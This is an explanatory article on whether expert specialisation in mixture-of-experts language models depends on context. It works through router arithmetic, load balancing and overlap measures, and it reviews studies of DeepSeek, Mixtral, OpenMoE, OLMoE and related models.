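# Does an expert's specialisation in a mixture-of-experts model depend on context?

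## What it means for an expert to specialise

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few of them to process each piece of input. This design is now the usual one for large language models, which read text as tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks). It lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token, because only the chosen experts run.

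Some studies of mixture-of-experts models report experts that specialise in code or biology. Others report that the same word goes to different experts in different texts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, say the literature is divided over whether experts specialise in broad subjects or in particular tokens and bits of syntax. They argue that experts have roles narrower than a subject, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, found that words in similar contexts go to the same experts more consistently than words in different contexts. These claims may not conflict, because they may concern different properties of an expert. Distinguishing those properties requires knowing how a mixture-of-experts layer works.

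### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers (several dozen in the large ones) that every token passes through in turn. At each layer a token has a hidden state, a vector of some thousands of numbers that represents it at that point. Two operations update the vector. Attention adds information from earlier tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. With $X$ for the hidden states that enter the layer and $\mathrm{LN}$ for a step that rescales each vector, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write this as

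$$H = X + \mathrm{SelfAttention}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = H + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(H)).$$

A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ feed-forward networks, the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, in place of the single $\mathrm{FFN}$. Let $h$ be one token's row of $\mathrm{LN}(H)$. The router is a matrix $R$ with one row for each expert, and it scores all the experts at once:

$$s = Rh.$$

Expert $i$ scores highly when $h$ points in roughly the direction of row $i$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-$k$ selection. To decide how much each of them counts, it usually applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

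$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

These numbers supply the routing weights $g_i$, and the output of the layer is the weighted sum over the selected set $S$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h).$$

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and $k = 2$, the softmax gives 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, and the router keeps the top two, which together hold 0.79. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, an engineering guide from the Vector Institute in Canada, explain that some models use these numbers unchanged, while many recent ones rescale them to sum to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. Without the rescaling, a layer whose router spreads its probability thinly would produce a small output for that reason alone. Either way, a tally of selected experts would not show that the expert that scored 0.5, which contributes nothing, was only half a point behind the one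 that scored 1, or that the expert that scored 1 has little more than a third of the top expert's weight.

The experts have an inner structure of their own. Herbst and colleagues give the typical form as

$$E_i(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where the three $W$ matrices belong to that expert, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth non-linear function, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. The entries of the vector inside the large brackets are the expert's neurons. Different inputs drive different neurons, so a single expert can produce quite different outputs.

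Many models also have shared experts. *EMO* (2026), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models, distinguishes routed experts, only some of which process each token, from shared experts, which process every token. The model adds the outputs of both together. According to ElKady and colleagues, models usually include shared experts to keep broadly useful language patterns in one place, so that the routed experts can handle more specific material.

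Recent models select a very small fraction of a very large pool of experts. The figures below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a larger and a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; the model card of *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters; and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 688 billion parameters.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Proportion selected | Shared experts |
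|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | about 1 in 43 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1 in 56 | 2 |
| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 1 in 32 | 1 |

Each mixture-of-experts layer selects from its own set of experts. Kimi K3 has 92 of these layers and more than 82,000 routed experts in total. Expert 17 in one layer is unrelated to expert 17 in the next, despite the shared number.

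A router without constraints tends to waste most of this pool. ElKady and colleagues describe the cycle: the experts that do well early in training attract most of the tokens, the others get too little training signal to improve, and a layer of 128 experts ends up using a handful. Load balancing is the name for the measures against this. The most common is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. If $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average softmax probability of expert $i$ over those tokens, the term is

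$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

with $\alpha$ setting its strength. When traffic is perfectly even, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$ and the term comes to $\alpha$. When one expert takes everything, it comes to $\alpha N$. *DeepSeek-V4* relies mainly on another method, which adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score during selection, raising it for under-used experts and lowering it for over-used ones. A loss with the small weight of 0.0001 then guards against extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

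Load balancing controls how many tokens an expert gets, but not which ones. Two experts can process the same number of tokens even if one gets only code and the other gets a sample of everything. As ElKady and colleagues point out, experts with comparable traffic can also learn redundant functions. Balancing does discourage very narrow roles somewhat. In a perfectly balanced layer of A.X K2, every routed expert would process one token in 32. Closing brackets in LaTeX are surely much rarer than that in ordinary training text, so an expert that handled them would have to handle something else as well. Real balancing is looser than this, so the arithmetic is a reason to expect experts with mixed roles, but not proof of them.

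### How context reaches the router

The router's only input is $h$, so context can affect its choice only by changing $h$. Before the first layer, a token's hidden state is its embedding, a vector that the model looks up by token identity (which vocabulary item the token is). Every "bank" therefore starts with the same embedding. Attention then compares the token with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the vector. It adds something different to "bank" after "muddy river" than after "the central", and later layers build on the difference. As a result, one token identity has many possible hidden states at any given layer, roughly one for every text that can come before it. Wang and colleagues expect the states in early layers to depend mainly on token identity and those in deeper layers to depend more on context.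 Since the router applies the same matrix $R$ to every hidden state at a given layer, tokens with similar hidden states receive similar scores.

Context here means only the text before the token, which can include the instructions, the user's question, and the model's reply so far. If "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was insolvent" each start a document, the word "bank" has the same hidden states in both and goes to the same experts, because the words that settle its meaning have not yet appeared. The difference in meaning can affect routing only at later tokens.

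In some layers, context cannot affect the choice of expert. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that in the first three mixture-of-experts layers of both DeepSeek-V4 models, a hash function picks the experts from the token's ID number. In these layers, "bank" therefore goes to the same six routed experts whatever the context. The output of those experts can still depend on context, because the vector they process has already been through attention and carries some information from the surrounding text, such as mentions of a river or a finance ministry.

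### Three questions that the word "specialise" runs together

Asking whether specialisation depends on context can mean any of the following, and each calls for a different comparison.

- **Does a token's choice of expert change with context?** A researcher keeps the token fixed, changes the text before it, and records which experts the router selects.
- **Does one expert serve several unrelated kinds of input?** The researcher picks an expert, collects the tokens that reach it, and looks for groups among them. An expert with several unrelated groups is polysemantic.
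- **Does a selected expert do different work in different contexts?** Token and expert both stay fixed, and the researcher compares what the expert puts out as the surrounding text varies.

Whether the router's choice of an expert depends on context, whether the expert handles one kind of input, and whether its output has a consistent effect are separate questions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the router selects expert 17 for the word "cell" after a paragraph about microscopes but not after a paragraph about prisons, so the choice depends on context. If the expert's other inputs are also biology vocabulary, such as "nucleus" and "membrane", and its output always raises the probability of the same family of technical words, it still handles one kind of input and has one kind of effect. If the router also selects it for semicolons in computer code, the expert is polysemantic, but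 its selection for "cell" depends on context as before. Now suppose instead that it receives no semicolons, and that its output for "cell" favours "wall" after a textbook passage and "culture" after a laboratory protocol. The expert's effect on the next word then changes with context, but a record of the router's choices would not show this, because the router selected the same expert for the same word both times.

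Whether an expert does "different work" is the hardest of these to settle, because there is no standard for what counts as the same work. An expert is a mathematical function, and a change in its input will nearly always change its output a little. A function that adds one to a number returns 4 for 3 and 10 for 9, but it does the same job both times. The question is meaningful only once a researcher defines "the same job", such as raising the probability of the same next words or having the same effect on the model's answer when removed.

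Routing specialisation is the degree to which an expert receives some inputs more often than others. Functional specialisation is the degree to which its output does one identifiable job. Neither guarantees the other. One expert might receive only medical text and another only legal text while both do the same thing to the vectors they receive. A shared expert receives every token, so it has no routing specialisation, but it might still have a well-defined job. Herbst and colleagues add that selection gives an expert only the opportunity to contribute. The expert may output a vector close to zero, in which case selecting it has very little effect on the model's prediction.

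### What can change when the weights do not

After training, $R$ and the matrices of every expert are fixed, whether the model is processing a poem or a tax form. So when someone says that an expert's role changes with context, the change can only be in the expert's inputs, its outputs, or the label people give it. Its inputs may change because the new text contains other tokens or gives the same tokens other hidden states, and its outputs may change as a result. Or only the label may change. For example, a researcher who studies an expert on program code might call it a bracket expert, and a colleague who studies the same expert on legal opinions might call it a citation expert, when it handles the end of any parenthesis.

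The last case suggests a working definition based on comparing descriptions of an expert's role in two kinds of text. What the descriptions have in common is the expert's intrinsic specialisation, and what differs is its contextual specialisation. A role that stays the same between Python and C programs may change in French novels, so the strength of a claim that a role is intrinsic depends on the range of texts compared.

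An expert can have a stable role even when the router's choice of expert for a token depends on context. *RouterInterp* (2026), a study that describes experts in words, warns in its instructions for writing those descriptions that the same token occurs both where an expert is active and where it is not. Its example of a good description is an opening bracket directly after a function name in Python code. The router's choice for an opening bracket depends on context here, but an expert that fit this description everywhere would have a stable role, which could only be stated by mentioning the context. So if a word reaches different experts in different texts, that alone is not evidence that experts lack stable roles. It does count against the narrower view that token identity alone decides the expert. *RouterInterp* also asks for a separate description of each distinct mode when an expert has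 several, so it allows for experts that no single phrase covers.

### Measuring overlap between sets of experts

Comparisons of routing need a number for how far two sets of experts agree. The most common one is the Jaccard similarity, the count of experts in both sets divided by the count of experts in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a word goes to experts {3, 17, 40, 88} in one text and {5, 17, 61, 90} in another. The sets share expert 17 and contain seven different experts in total, so $J = 1/7$, or 14.3%. This is lower than the 25% of each set that is shared. Sharing two of the four experts gives 2/6, or 33.3%, and sharing three gives 3/5, or 60%.

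These values appear in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares the experts chosen for "bank" after "muddy river" and after "The central" and reports overlaps of 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3% at three successive routing steps. The paper presents this as proof that routing follows meaning. One word in two short phrases is weak evidence for that, because the phrases differ in their wording as well as in the sense of "bank", but the example shows that the choice of experts can change while the token stays the same.

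Whether an overlap of 14.3% is low depends on the overlap expected by chance. It is high if the layer has 1,024 experts, since two random sets of four would share even one member in only about 1 comparison in 64. It is low if the layer has only eight experts, where two such sets would share two members on average. Jaccard similarity also ignores routing weights, so an expert that dominates the sum counts the same as one that barely contributes.

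Figures for whole texts measure overall expert use rather than how individual words are routed. Wang and colleagues rank the experts by how often a text uses them, keep the smallest group that accounts for a chosen share of the selections, such as 80%, and compute the Jaccard similarity between the groups for two texts. Two texts can score highly on this measure even if the model sends every word they share to different experts in each text, as long as the totals are similar.

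## Why a fixed router sends the same word to different experts

A layer's router applies the same matrix to every token, but it can send "bank" to one set of experts in a text about rivers and another in a text about money. A calculation short enough to do by hand explains this, and also why context should matter less in early layers. Wang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove two general results. These results concern how the router selects experts, not what the experts do, so they don't by themselves settle whether the word "myth" in the paper's title is justified.

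### Two experts and one ambiguous word

In a simple example, a layer has two experts, a router that selects one of them, and hidden states of two numbers. The router's rows are (1, 0) for expert 1 and (0, 1) for expert 2, so expert 1's score is the first number in the hidden state and expert 2's score is the second. The word "bank" itself always contributes (1, 0.8), and attention adds (0.5, 0) after a text on finance and (0, 0.5) after a text on rivers. In an early layer, attention has mixed in less of the surrounding text, so we assume it adds only a fifth as much.

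| Text before "bank" | Hidden state and scores | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | (1.5, 0.8) | Expert 1 |
| River | (1, 1.3) | Expert 2 |
| Finance, early layer | (1.1, 0.8) | Expert 1 |
| River, early layer | (1, 0.9) | Expert 1 |

The router's weights are the same in all four rows. The word alone puts expert 1 ahead by 0.2, so the river text changes the choice only if it adds more than 0.2 to expert 2's score. It adds 0.5 at full strength and 0.1 in the early layer. In the early layer, expert 1's softmax probability is 0.57 after the finance text and 0.52 after the river text, but the router selects expert 1 both times, so a record of selected experts would be the same. A context that added (0.3, 0.3) would not change the choice at any strength, because it would raise both scores equally.

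Real hidden states do not separate this neatly into word and context. By the middle of a model, several layers have transformed the mixture of the two, and there is usually no way to tell what "bank" contributed. But whatever makes two hidden states differ, the difference in their scores is still $R$ times the difference between the hidden states.

*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) measures how routing varies with depth in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts per layer. The researchers had the model write 851 versions of a sorting function in C, aligned the programs, and compared the experts selected at matching positions. Where two substantially different programs had the same token, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.709 in the first layer, which means they shared between six and seven of the eight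 experts. By layer 20 it had fallen to 0.437, or roughly five of the eight. Where the tokens differed, similarity rose from 0.101 in the first layer to 0.223 in layer 14, compared with 0.016 for random sets of experts. Routing therefore depends mostly on the token at the start and more on context in the middle layers, as in the example. Even in the first layer, the same token doesn't always get the same experts, because attention comes before the router there too. All the programs answered one prompt, so their contexts differed far less than finance and rivers do, and the same word in unrelated texts might share fewer experts.

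### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues puts a limit on how far apart the scores of two tokens can be. Stack the hidden states of many tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix. They vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a standard tool, the singular value decomposition, ranks the directions by how much of the data lies along them. Let $\Pi_r$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector in the top $r$ directions, and let $I$ be the operation that leaves a vector as it is. Then for any two of the tokens, $i$ and $j$,

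$$\|Rh_i - Rh_j\| \;\le\; \|R\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| \;+\; \|R(I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. On the right, $\|R\Pi_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions, and it multiplies the distance between the two hidden states in those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the hidden states barely differ there.

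The proof takes three steps. First, we split the difference $h_i - h_j$ into its part in the main directions and the rest. Because $R$ is linear, we can then apply it to each part separately. Finally, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so we add the two lengths and replace the first with its largest possible value. In the two-expert example the router stretches nothing, so the two uses of "bank" are 0.71 apart both as hidden states and as scores, compared with 0.14 in the early layer.

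A cruder limit, $\|R\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$, follows from linearity alone. The version with $\Pi_r$ can be tighter, because a router might have large weights in directions that hidden states never use. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Wang and colleagues found that with $r = 1200$ the hidden states differed very little outside the main directions, which the argument requires. They also found that the actual score differences were far below both limits, and that the two limits were fairly close, since a trained router responds mostly to directions in which the data vary. The inequality therefore guarantees that tokens with nearly identical hidden states get nearly identical scores, but it does not predict how much two tokens' scores will differ.

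Similar scores can still lead to different experts, because selection has a cut-off. In the example, hidden states of (1, 0.99) and (1, 1.01) are almost identical but go to different experts. If the last expert selected leads the first one rejected by some margin, the selected set can change only when at least one score moves by half that margin or more. A test in the paper's appendix suggests that narrow margins are common. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, kept only the main 1,200 of the hidden states' 2,048 directions, and ran the router again. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only reorder the selected experts. Still, the removed directions have a large effect on the lower ranks, even though they barely affect the distance between hidden states.

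The proposition does not cover the hash-routed layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, where two different words with nearly the same hidden state could still go to different experts.

Wang and colleagues checked the proposition by running 16 web texts through five models. At the middle layer of each model, they plotted the distance between the hidden states of every pair of tokens against the distance between their scores. The points form a triangle, which is narrow at one corner because tokens with similar hidden states also have similar scores. When the hidden states are dissimilar, the scores may be close together, far apart or anywhere in between.

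Similar hidden states get similar router scores because any linear map, even one filled with random numbers, keeps nearby points nearby, so this result isn't specific to language models. It is more informative that tokens with very different hidden states can also get almost the same scores, because part of a hidden state has no effect on the router. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. They are sufficient for similar scores, but they cannot be necessary if dissimilar states can use the same experts, as the body of the paper acknowledges. Two tokens can therefore go to the same expert even if the model represents them differently.

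### Load balancing and the directions that all tokens share

Part of a hidden state may be common to every token in a layer. If that part favours one expert, every token leans towards it, and load balancing works against exactly this. Proposition 2 describes the result. Wang and colleagues write the hidden state of token $t$ as $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the $\xi_t$ are independent individual parts that average to zero. In place of the usual balancing term they use a simpler one,

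$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}(R) = \Big\| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(Rh_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \Big\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $N$ ones. This is zero when the $N$ experts have equal softmax probability on average.

For scores close to zero, the softmax is nearly a straight-line function. Each expert's probability is about $1/N$, plus $1/N$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over tokens cancels the individual parts $\xi_t$, and what remains is

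$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}(R) \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\,\big\| R\mu - \overline{R\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \big\|^2,$$

with $\overline{R\mu}$ for the average entry of $R\mu$. The loss is therefore smallest when all the entries of $R\mu$ are equal. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score and has no influence on which experts win. Suppose every hidden state in the two-expert layer contained a shared part of (1, 0). With rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), expert 1 would start one point ahead for every token. With rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), the shared part would add 0.5 to both scores, and only the second number in the hidden state would decide.

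The result depends on the strong assumptions that the router's scores are small and that it is trained only to balance load. A router that strongly favours some experts has large scores, and real training mainly rewards good predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore expect a real router to reduce the influence of shared directions without removing it. Which directions count as shared also depends on the tokens the loss averages over. If a batch contained only medical text, the features common to medical text would be part of $\mu$, so the size and variety of batches matter in training.

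In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with a load-balancing loss, the hidden states within a text become more alike with depth. After layer 11 the hidden states keep converging but the router's outputs do not, and the router responds only weakly to the dominant direction that the hidden states share. The router in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose developers also used the loss, responds less to this dominant direction than to the next two. Wang and colleagues found no such suppression of the dominant direction in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, whose developers balanced the experts without the loss.

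This contrast fits the proposition but does not show that the loss is the cause, because the two models without the loss were also trained with a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), Muon instead of AdamW. Wang and colleagues observe that the optimiser alters the hidden states. In Trinity-Mini the hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

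Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting weights and for the same number of tokens, one with a load-balancing loss (and a small penalty on large router scores) and the other with only adjustable biases. They then measured the cosine similarity between the rows of each router, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At three layers, it averaged 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

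Their explanation is that the loss adjusts every row on every token, including the rows of experts the token never reaches, so all the rows absorb some of the average hidden state. If so, the average would add a similar amount to every expert's score, as Proposition 2 requires. The experiment links a change in the router's geometry to the balancing method, with the optimiser held constant. It does not test the proposition directly, because it compares the rows with one another and not with the shared direction.

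### Whole texts and scrambled texts

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of hidden states and expert use on whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 on mathematics. For each text, they scaled the hidden-state vectors at the middle layer to equal length, averaged them, and counted how often the model used each expert. They then compared pairs of texts by the cosine similarity of their averages and of their counts. In all five models, pairs with more similar averages also had more similar counts. Pairs of one web text and one mathematics text had less similar averages than pairs from the same collection.

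A simple explanation for why studies that count routing by subject find differences is that mathematical texts occupy a different region of the space of hidden states from general web pages, and the router sends different regions to different experts. However, this comparison does not separate the effect of subject from that of style or vocabulary. Mathematical writing is full of symbols that rarely appear elsewhere, and those symbols alone would produce a difference between the averages for the two kinds of text.

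In another test, Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts. This lowered the router's confidence, measured as the highest softmax probability it gives to any expert, averaged over tokens. They attribute the drop to hidden states that lie less along the directions to which the router responds most, which would make its scores more even.

A shuffled text contains the same tokens as the original, so average confidence would not have changed if scores depended on token identity alone. The arrangement of the text must therefore affect the scores. The test does not show how often the selected experts changed. Scrambled text is also very unlike what a model usually processes, so the size of the effect may differ between two ordinary contexts. Wang and colleagues and others have also compared the same word in two natural contexts, which is the relevant evidence for that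 case.

### From geometry to "myth"

According to the subtitle of Wang and colleagues' paper, routing reflects geometry but "not necessarily" domain expertise. The claim about geometry is almost unavoidable as an account of how the router works, since a linear router responds only to where a hidden state lies. The contrast with domain expertise is harder to defend. A model may well place medical text in one region and legal text in another, and routing by geometry would then also be routing by domain. The gap between web and mathematics texts suggests that something like this happens.

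*RouterInterp* gives more direct evidence that the geometry has meaning. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a short list of active features, many of which people can describe in words. These features predicted which experts gpt-oss-20b would select with a macro-F1 of 0.73, a score averaged over experts that reaches 1 only with no misses and no false alarms. But twenty features per expert fell into about 11 clusters of meaning on average, compared with 1 for a single coherent subject and about 17 for random assignment. So the router responds to meaningful differences, but the inputs it sends to one expert are more varied than a label such as "medicine" implies.

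The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. In it, Wang and colleagues call expert specialisation crucial to how well these models work, and argue only that nobody should expect it to match human categories unless models are trained for that. They base this argument on measurements of deep layers and generated answers, not on the two propositions.

The second reason the propositions do not justify the word "myth" is that neither contains $E_i$, the function that an expert computes. Proposition 1 holds for a layer whether its experts are all copies of a single network or each has a sharply different job, so it cannot settle whether experts have functional specialisations.

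Training does link selection to what an expert computes. Ahrac and colleagues derive the link from the gradients, the quantities that determine how each weight changes. When expert $i$ processes a token with hidden state $h$, the gradients for its row of the router, $r_i$, and for any row $w$ of its matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ are

$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, h, \qquad \nabla_{w}\mathcal{L} = \delta\, h,$$

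where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. Both rows move along the same vector $h$, by different amounts. Over training, each builds up a weighted sum of the hidden states that went to expert $i$, so a high score for a new token suggests that it resembles the tokens on which the expert learned.

They tested this on the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE (a small open model), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the selected expert responded more strongly when its router score was higher. They also removed the part of the expert's input along $r_i$, one layer at a time, while keeping the selected experts and routing weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing other directions taken from the same experts' weights. The expert therefore also uses the information that the router uses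 to choose it. These tests do not show what the expert does with that information.

The router's choice is not arbitrary even when experts overlap. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined six models and found that the distance between different experts' directions was about the same as the variation within a single expert. Yet in all 39 comparisons that held the higher-ranked choices fixed, the router's lower-ranked choices suited the token better than control experts with similar traffic.

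### A router that separates tasks by construction

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that routing by geometry can coexist with perfect specialisation, at least for a very simple kind of language. In their model, a task consists of sentence templates with two blanks and a table of facts to fill them. One task might have the template "_ is in _" with the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain, and another "_ is spoken widely in _" with English–Canada and Hindi–India.

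They show that for any finite set of such tasks, a single-layer transformer with two attention heads and one expert per task can send each partial sentence to the expert for its task. The total probability it gives to valid next words can be as close to 1 as one likes. Each expert needs at most as many neurons as its number of templates times the maximum template length, plus the maximum size of a fact table. For example, 240 neurons would be enough for five templates of up to eight words and a fact table of up to 200 facts.

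The construction divides the hidden state into two halves. One attention head produces a vector that depends only on the template and the current position in it, and the other produces a vector that depends only on the subject, such as "Paris". The router's weights are zero for the subject's half. The construction uses attention weights that make the template vectors linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so a linear router can assign any scores to each one. Within the selected expert, one group of neurons supplies the next word of the template and another looks up the fact.

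In this model the word "in" goes to one expert after "Paris is" and to a different one after "English is spoken widely", so its routing depends on context. The router is linear, as Proposition 1 requires, and each expert has exactly one job.

The proof also requires more separation between tasks than its stated assumptions provide. After "Paris is" and "English is", the template half of the hidden state is the same, because it leaves out the subject. A router that uses only that half cannot send the two openings to different experts, so the routing claim holds only once the templates have diverged.

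The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on sentences built from a public database of facts. Ordinary training produced diffuse routing with no clear match between tasks and experts, and adding a load-balancing loss did not produce one either. A clear match appeared only when they added a loss that used task labels to specify the correct expert. With 20 tasks and seven experts, accuracy was 89.6% under ordinary training, 90.1% with load balancing and 91.2% with the task-label loss. A model with a single expert already reached 87.6%, so ordinary training could improve predictions only slightly by dividing the tasks cleanly.

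## Counting which experts each kind of text uses

The router's choices are easy to record, so the most common test for specialisation is to count them. A researcher runs texts from several domains through a model, counts how often the router selects each expert in each domain, and compares the counts with a base rate, usually the rate expected under even routing. If an expert receives far more than its even share of medical text, it appears to specialise in medicine.

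Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define two such measures. Let $n_D$ be the number of tokens in domain $D$, and $n_{i,D}$ the number of those for which expert $i$ is among the $k$ selected. Let $n_x$ and $n_{i,x}$ be the same counts for all occurrences of one vocabulary item $x$. Then

$$\text{domain specialisation} = \frac{n_{i,D}}{n_D}, \qquad \text{vocabulary specialisation} = \frac{n_{i,x}}{n_x}.$$

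In a layer that selects $k$ of $N$ experts for each token, even routing gives a base rate of $k/N$ on both measures. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so its base rate is 12.5%. Both measures are shares of the text, not of the expert's input. A shared expert, which processes every token, would score 100% in every domain, so a score is informative only when compared with the base rate and the scores for other domains.

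### How brackets can make a code expert

Suppose an expert receives every "{" token, regardless of context, and no other tokens. Suppose also that "{" makes up 60 of every 1,000 tokens of code and 1 of every 1,000 tokens of news. If a researcher runs the model on equal amounts of both, 60 of every 61 tokens that reach the expert, or 98%, come from code. A count by domain would label it a code expert, even though the surrounding text doesn't affect whether it is selected.

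Load balancing would give this expert more tokens, but the problem would remain. With 8 of 64 experts selected, an average expert receives 125 of every 1,000 tokens. If this expert also received 65 non-bracket tokens per 1,000 in both kinds of text, it would receive 12.5% of tokens in code and 6.6% in news, and brackets alone would still account for the near-doubling.

The difference between two domains always splits into a part due to vocabulary and a part due to context. Let $p_A(x)$ be the share of domain $A$'s tokens that are item $x$, and $q_A(x)$ the share of those occurrences that go to the expert. With bars for the average of the two domains, the expert's scores in $A$ and $B$ differ by

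$$\underbrace{\sum_x \big(p_A(x)-p_B(x)\big)\,\bar q(x)}_{\text{vocabulary}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x \bar p(x)\,\big(q_A(x)-q_B(x)\big)}_{\text{context}}.$$

For the bracket expert the vocabulary part is 0.059 and the context part is zero. A count by domain gives only the total.

The total can also hide an effect of context. Suppose "class" and "return" each make up 5 of every 1,000 tokens in both code and news, and an expert receives "class" only in code and "return" only in news. The expert receives 5 tokens per 1,000 in each domain, so the count shows no preference between domains, even though every selection depends on context. Later studies separate the effect of context from that of token frequency by comparing the same token types across domains.

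### The early counts

The best-known early count found almost no difference between subjects. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) examined Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, which selects two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers. They ran texts from the Pile, a public collection sorted by source, and compared expert use in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. Physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers all used the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only slightly, mainly in the first and last layers. When the researchers coloured individual tokens by expert, they saw that indentation in code always went to the same experts and that "self" in Python often did. They concluded that routing follows syntax more than subject.

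"Mixtral of Experts" also reports how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, which random assignment would produce 12.5% of the time. In the first layer the figure was about 14% for every source, and in the middle layer it ranged from 24% to 28%. Neighbouring tokens are usually different vocabulary items with almost the same text before them, so a router that responded only to token identity should produce few repeats. An overused expert could also produce repeats, but to reach 28% on its own it would have to be the first choice for about half of all tokens, and Muennighoff and colleagues found every Mixtral expert close to its even share. Some repeats may also occur because neighbours are similar kinds of token, such as two pieces of a formula. Still, the difference between the layers suggests that context influenced Mixtral's router by the middle of the model.

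A month after the Mixtral paper, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenMoE* that routing was almost independent of context. Their model had 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, and they mostly examined the third such layer. Texts from arXiv, books, GitHub, Wikipedia and the web used the experts about evenly, and so did four programming languages. Natural languages differed more clearly. In translations of the same talks, simplified and traditional Chinese both favoured experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean favoured expert 14.

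The strongest pattern appeared when they grouped tokens by vocabulary item. The fragment "ed" went to only a few experts, whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". They called this "context-independent specialisation". As in the bracket example, it explained a mild preference for code and mathematics that they had seen in expert 21, whose most frequent tokens included the equals sign and the line break.

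Xue and colleagues go on to describe the finding as "always the same expert", which is a stronger claim than "only a few experts", because context could still decide among the few. The finding has also not held up as a general rule. Hayashi and colleagues compared generated programs and found that the same token shared fewer experts in the middle layers than in the first, which counts against it, as do tests that place one word in different contexts. OpenMoE was a weak model, scoring 26.2% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%, so its hidden states may have carried little context for the router to respond to.

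Xue and colleagues also found that routing for "ed" and "an" barely changed between saved versions of the model, even after they cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. They inferred that the routes had settled during the warm-up stage, but they saved a version only every 200 billion tokens, so they could not observe that early period. Muennighoff and colleagues examined an earlier point in training with OLMoE. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the selected experts matched those of the finished model, and after 40% of training, up to about 80% did. Random selection would match 12.5%. Routes therefore form early, but at the 1% mark at least three of the eight experts selected per token still differed from the final selection.

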